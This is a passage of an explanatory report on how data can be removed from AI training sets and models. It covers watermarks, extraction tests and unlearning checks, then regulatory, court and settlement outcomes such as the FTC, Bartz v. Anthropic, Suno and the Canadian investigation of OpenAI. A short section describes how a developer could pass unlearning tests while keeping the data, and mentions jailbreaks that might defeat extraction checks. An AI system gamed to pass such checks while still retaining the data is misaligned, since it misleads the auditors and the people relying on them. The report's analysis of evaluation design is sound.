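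A publisher can also mark its text by slightly favouring certain words, chosen with a secret key. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a model showed detectable traces of such a mark when as little as 5% of its training text carried it. A large publisher might supply 5% of a small specialised dataset, but a choir could not supply that share of a web crawl.

Markers are better evidence that a developer used a document than that it removed one. A developer could delete every nine-digit number from the choir's page but leave the address, and the missing marker would then wrongly suggest a successful removal.

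### Extraction tests

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence that the model was trained on that passage, because it is very unlikely to have produced the passage by chance. GEMA used this kind of evidence against OpenAI. It works much better for novels and song lyrics than for short addresses.

Extraction attempts can show that a removal failed, but not that it succeeded. If a chatbot reveals the address in a share p of its answers, the chance that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 300 attempts would all miss it about 5% of the time. So after 300 clean answers, a tester can be 95% confident only that the chatbot reveals the address in less than 1% of its answers to those questions. Different wording or a jailbreak could give a different result.

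### Passing a test without removing the data

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the available checks and finds no standard framework. It divides them into checks of a model's answers and checks of its weights or the calculations behind those answers. A dishonest developer could pass some checks of each kind while keeping the data. This is easiest when the developer knows the test in advance, because it can then change only the model's response to that test.

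The survey cites research in which the same model passed one check and failed another, so a developer that runs five tests and publishes only the best result may mislead people even without falsifying any results. It would be safer for the auditor to choose the tests, keep the exact questions private and publish every result.

The lack of a standard also makes it hard for a lawyer or regulator to specify what a developer must prove. In *The AI right to unlearn*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, Kolpakov mentions a 2023 research competition that tried to create common benchmarks, but finds no consensus on what counts as successful erasure.

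### What a requester can learn today

Someone in the treasurer's position usually has only the developer's reply and the chatbot itself to check. Under the GDPR, people can also ask for a copy of their data. Under CNIL's guidance on AI, the developer must provide extracts from the training dataset if the treasurer needs them to exercise other rights, and CNIL recommends including any labels and notes attached to the data in an easily understood form. If the treasurer asks again after the deletion, the developer should find none of their data in the dataset, assuming it can still identify that data.

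A developer that confirms the model has memorised the data must say so. When someone has asked for a copy, the developer should also share the results of its investigation, including examples of outputs that contain the data. If it can't rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends saying that too. A developer that still has the training data should confirm that it used the person's data for training.

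An honest reply to the treasurer might therefore explain that the developer trained the current model in January and deleted the choir's page in May, that it can't rule out memorisation, and that a filter will block the address until the next model is ready. CNIL also considers it good practice to publicly announce updates to datasets and models, so that people can see how far the developer has carried out their requests.

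Most of this is recommendation, and the treasurer has to trust the developer's account of its own tests. The treasurer can check only the claim about outputs alone. Trying many wordings helps, with web search turned off if the product allows it. It is safer to leave the address out of the questions, since the developer may train future models on users' conversations.

If the developer has published the weights, a specialist could also measure the probability the model assigns to the address after the treasurer's name. If the weights are private, the treasurer can complain to a data protection authority, which can demand access to the developer's data and equipment under Article 58 of the GDPR.

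## What have regulators, courts and settlements made developers do?

Regulators and courts can order developers to make changes that a requester can only ask for, and a large rights holder can bargain for them. The table lists the main demand in each of seven disputes and what happened to the dataset, the model and the outputs.

| Dispute | Main demand | Dataset | Model | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
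| US regulator and Everalbum, a photo app | Delete the photos and anything built from them | Deleted | Deleted | Ended with the model |
| Authors and Anthropic | Payment for pirated books | Pirated files to be destroyed | No change | No change |
| Warner Music and Suno, a song generator | No training on unlicensed songs | Replaced | Replaced | Requests for known artists or songs blocked |
| Researchers and LAION | No links to child sexual abuse material | Known links removed | No change to models already trained | No change |
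| Film studios and OpenAI's Sora 2 | No use of characters without permission | No announced change | No announced change | More control for rights holders |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen and OpenAI | No false statements about him | No known change | No change ordered | False story stopped |
| Canadian regulators and OpenAI | Consent, and deletion on request | Personal details masked before training | Old models retired | Blocklist |

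### Deleting the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy whole models trained on improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*. Everalbum, for example, kept pictures from people who had deactivated their accounts and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data within 90 days, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so.

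Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a company that deletes only the photos still benefits from having used them, because a model is a product of its training data. The FTC had already ordered the destruction of algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

The words "in whole or in part" also avoid most problems of proof. Nobody had to show that Everalbum's models had memorised a particular face, or test whether an unlearning method had worked.

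Mintz lists three later settlements with the same remedy. One involved children's data that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected through a weight-loss app. Another was with Edmodo, which ran an education platform. The third was with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters.

All of these were specialised systems. Face-recognition networks of the 2010s usually had tens of millions of weights, roughly a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 70B, and a company could train another one cheaply on lawful data. If the same wording were applied to a chatbot, a company could have to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because a few pages of its training data were collected unlawfully. The FTC was also acting against each company's general practices, not enforcing one person's request.

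The FTC may be moving away from requiring companies to delete data and algorithms. On 30 March 2026, it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement barred OkCupid from misrepresenting how it shares data but didn't require Clarifai to delete anything, as Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech* pointed out. That same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, but added that all options remained available.

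The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but on 7 April the company certified to the agency that it had deleted about 3 million photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that some Democrats had criticised the settlement as too weak. Losing models built on twelve-year-old photos probably did Clarifai little harm. The collection was also tiny by current standards, at about one four-thousandth the size of CommonPool.

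### Destroying the files and keeping the model

The largest copyright settlement over AI does not require the developer to change its models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors brought a class action against Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in northern California, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 each before costs.

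Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded and any copies made from them, unless it is legally required to keep them. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* mentions an exception for scanned copies.

One objector asked for the deletion of Anthropic's AI models, but the judge replied that this and similar requests went beyond the scope of the settlement. She also quoted Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. She did not present this as a finding of the court. If it is correct, those models contain nothing from this source to remove, although Anthropic may have trained them on other copies of the same books.

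The authors gave up only their claims about Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed books, up to 25 August 2025. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses that they kept all claims about outputs and future conduct. An author who gets a Claude model to reproduce their novel can therefore still sue. The owners of the 1,802 works who opted out of the settlement in time can also sue, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have already done so.

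The settlement also shows how an administrator can process hundreds of thousands of claims. The administrator identified each book by its copyright registration number, gathered contact details from more than 170 publishers and several authors' organisations, and sent notices to 594,945 possible owners. The notices reached owners of 99.5% of the books, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of them. The administrator's estimated expenses were about $15 million, or $31 a book.

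That cost was low because the settlement covered only books that had a standard book number or Amazon's equivalent and had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The judge refused to add others, whose owners keep their claims but receive nothing from the settlement. A picture of a fox on a portfolio site and the choir's contact page have no such number.

The $1.5 billion settlement compensated authors for past copying. The amount is about three times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4, so it could have paid for retraining instead.

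Payments have also been slow. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) records three notices of appeal in August 2026. Two came from law firms seeking a share of the legal fees and may not delay payments to authors. The third could cause a substantial delay. It came from a class member who objects to the fees, the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. Even without appeals, Anthropic's instalments run until September 2027.

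### Replacing the model

Record companies have come closer to getting the removal that many creators want. When Warner Music Group settled its lawsuit against Suno in November 2025, Suno promised to launch licensed models and retire its existing ones, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*.

Suno released the replacements, called v6, on 9 September 2026. It had trained the older models on tens of millions of songs, many of them copyrighted. Suno told MusicRadar (*Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*) that it had trained v6 from scratch on different data and would permanently retire all older models. The new training set includes recordings licensed from the music companies Warner and BMG, as well as data from Suno's users.

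This goes further than ordinary retraining, because Suno replaced the whole training collection. But if the user data include songs that people made with the old models, v6 could have learned some of the unlicensed music indirectly. Suno also still needs a filter, which stops users from asking directly for a song that resembles a known artist or track, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

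Suno's competitor Udio made a similar promise but has been slower to deliver. It settled with Universal Music in October 2025 and with Warner in November, with a new licensed service planned for 2026 under both agreements. Until then, Udio could keep its existing product running in a "walled garden", where it controls what users can do with their songs, with added fingerprinting and filters. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* describes these terms. On 10 September 2026, Universal was still developing the new service with Udio, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

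The record companies could threaten Suno and Udio with lawsuits, but they could also offer legal access to famous catalogues, which both developers wanted. Retiring the old models was one of the terms. A single illustrator can't offer a developer enough pictures to train a new model, and would struggle to pay for a lawsuit of that size. Songwriters outside the deals may still benefit, because retiring a model removes everyone's work from use at once.

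### Cleaning the dataset

LAION withdrew its image collection because of child sexual abuse material, without waiting for a court order. To prepare the new version, it compared the collection with lists of links and image hashes from child protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links from a table of about 5.5 billion. It also published the information others needed to clean their own copies.

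The matching was feasible because specialist organisations already maintain lists of known illegal images, and nobody argued that the images should stay. When an artist asks for work to be removed, there is usually no such list, and people usually disagree about whether the work should be removed.

Removal from Common Crawl's web archive has been much more disputed. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that publishers had asked Common Crawl to delete their articles and had been assured that the work was under way, but that the articles were still in the archives. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told the magazine that the archive's file format was meant to be unchangeable. The magazine also found that the search tool on Common Crawl's website showed no results for some publishers whose pages were still in the archives.

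Common Crawl denied misleading publishers. It said its crawler collects only publicly accessible pages, doesn't log in to websites and doesn't try to evade access restrictions. That answers the complaint about collecting the articles better than the complaint about deleting them. A publisher that relied on the search tool could have concluded that its articles were gone while developers were still downloading them.

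### Changing the outputs

OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and changed its policy on copyrighted characters within days. At first, rights holders had to opt out to keep their characters from appearing. Users quickly filled the Sora app with famous cartoon and game characters. On 3 October, chief executive Sam Altman announced that rights holders would get more detailed control, similar to the opt-in that already applied to real people's likenesses. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large film studios, responded that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not rights holders'.

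Altman's promise was only about which characters users could generate. He didn't offer to remove the studios' films from the training data or the weights.

Complaints about personal data have produced similar results. The privacy organisation noyb complained in April 2024 that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

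In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority after ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. noyb argues in *AI hallucinations* that this violates the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model.

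The false story had already stopped appearing by then. noyb attributed this to a change in ChatGPT, which now searched the web when someone asked about a person. noyb and Holmen still worried that the model itself might retain the falsehood, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports. But the model may never have stored the story and may have generated it anew each time, in which case there would be no training document to remove.

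### The Canadian investigation

The most detailed official examination of how a chatbot company handles removal requests comes from Canada. On 6 May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI collected too much personal information and did not give people an adequate way to access, correct or delete it.

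OpenAI told the regulators that removing one person's data from a trained model isn't currently feasible. It handles a deletion request in three steps instead:

1. It checks that the information belongs to the requester and to nobody else, usually by means of an email address or telephone number.
2. It adds the information to a blocklist, which filters apply to both users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers.
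3. It filters the information out of future training runs.

Many requests fail at the first step. If the requester has a common name and no other way to prove the connection, OpenAI reports only whether the name appears in its training data. The choir treasurer, who shares a name with a dentist, might receive only that answer, although OpenAI said it can also run limited checks on other specific identifiers. The company may also refuse requests from public figures, whom it generally identifies by whether they have a Wikipedia page.

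During the investigation, OpenAI introduced software that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in its data before training, though it still keeps the unmasked originals. The masking should reduce the number of requests that need individual handling. OpenAI also began handling correction requests by prompting ChatGPT to search the web for current information about the person. That could help someone in Holmen's position, but in the treasurer's case the search might find the page that contains the address.

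The federal commissioner accepted these measures. In its full findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concludes that people now have an adequate way to request deletion from "the outputs and training datasets of models", a phrase that does not include the weights. The commissioner took the technical difficulty into account and expects OpenAI to keep looking for better solutions.

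This is the clearest approval so far of combining a filter with prospective exclusion, but European developers can't rely on it. Canadian law has no explicit right to deletion, only a right to withdraw consent and a duty not to keep data longer than necessary. The commissioner also called the interpretation "pragmatic and flexible".

The provincial regulators were less satisfied. Those in British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI hasn't obtained, and can't obtain, consent for the scraped data its models depend on, so better filters don't solve the legal problem. Quebec's regulator accepted the new arrangements for individual rights but left its findings on consent and data retention unresolved, and it may still issue orders. None of the three told OpenAI to withdraw or retrain its current models. All four regulators are monitoring the company's commitments through quarterly reports.

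During the investigation, OpenAI also said that people rarely ask for access to their information in its training data, but it gave the regulators no recent statistics. The regulators noted that people often didn't know OpenAI had collected their information, which may partly explain the low number of requests.

### The Italian fine and the Irish commitments

European regulators have imposed less than their legal powers would allow. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 after finding, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, but neither measure would have changed the model.

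A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, solely on jurisdictional grounds, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Under the GDPR, one national authority leads the supervision of a company that operates across Europe. Ireland's DPC had recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided the case. The Garante should therefore have passed the case to the DPC.

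The court didn't consider whether the training was lawful, so that question remains open. A finding that it was unlawful would make erasure hardest to refuse. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind.

The Irish regulator is still focusing on data that companies haven't yet used. On 4 December 2026, it announced that several large technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents can read. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion that doesn't comply with the GDPR. The commitments also protect people who have never used an agent but write to someone who does.

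### Has any authority ordered a chatbot retrained?

No authority in these cases required a developer to retrain a general-purpose model, or apply unlearning to it, because individuals had asked for removal. *Machine Unlearning – A Potential Option for Remedy?*, an undated note by a US law firm, observes that unlearning has not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions. The changes that the UK regulator obtained from ten developers don't include unlearning either.

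The Munich judgments for GEMA come closest, since they treat songs memorised in the weights as an infringement. But they concern a collecting society's repertoire, and they leave the method of compliance to the developer. A court that strictly enforced one of these injunctions could, in practice, force the developer to retrain the model or use unlearning.

Authorities have ordered developers to delete small models and separate files, where compliance takes few resources and is fairly easy to describe. With large models, they have mostly accepted filters and promises about future training. This may be partly because developers replace their models faster than regulators can finish a case. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and told the Canadian regulators that it hadn't built its current models on either. When the regulators published their findings, GPT-4 had been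 out of service for more than a year.
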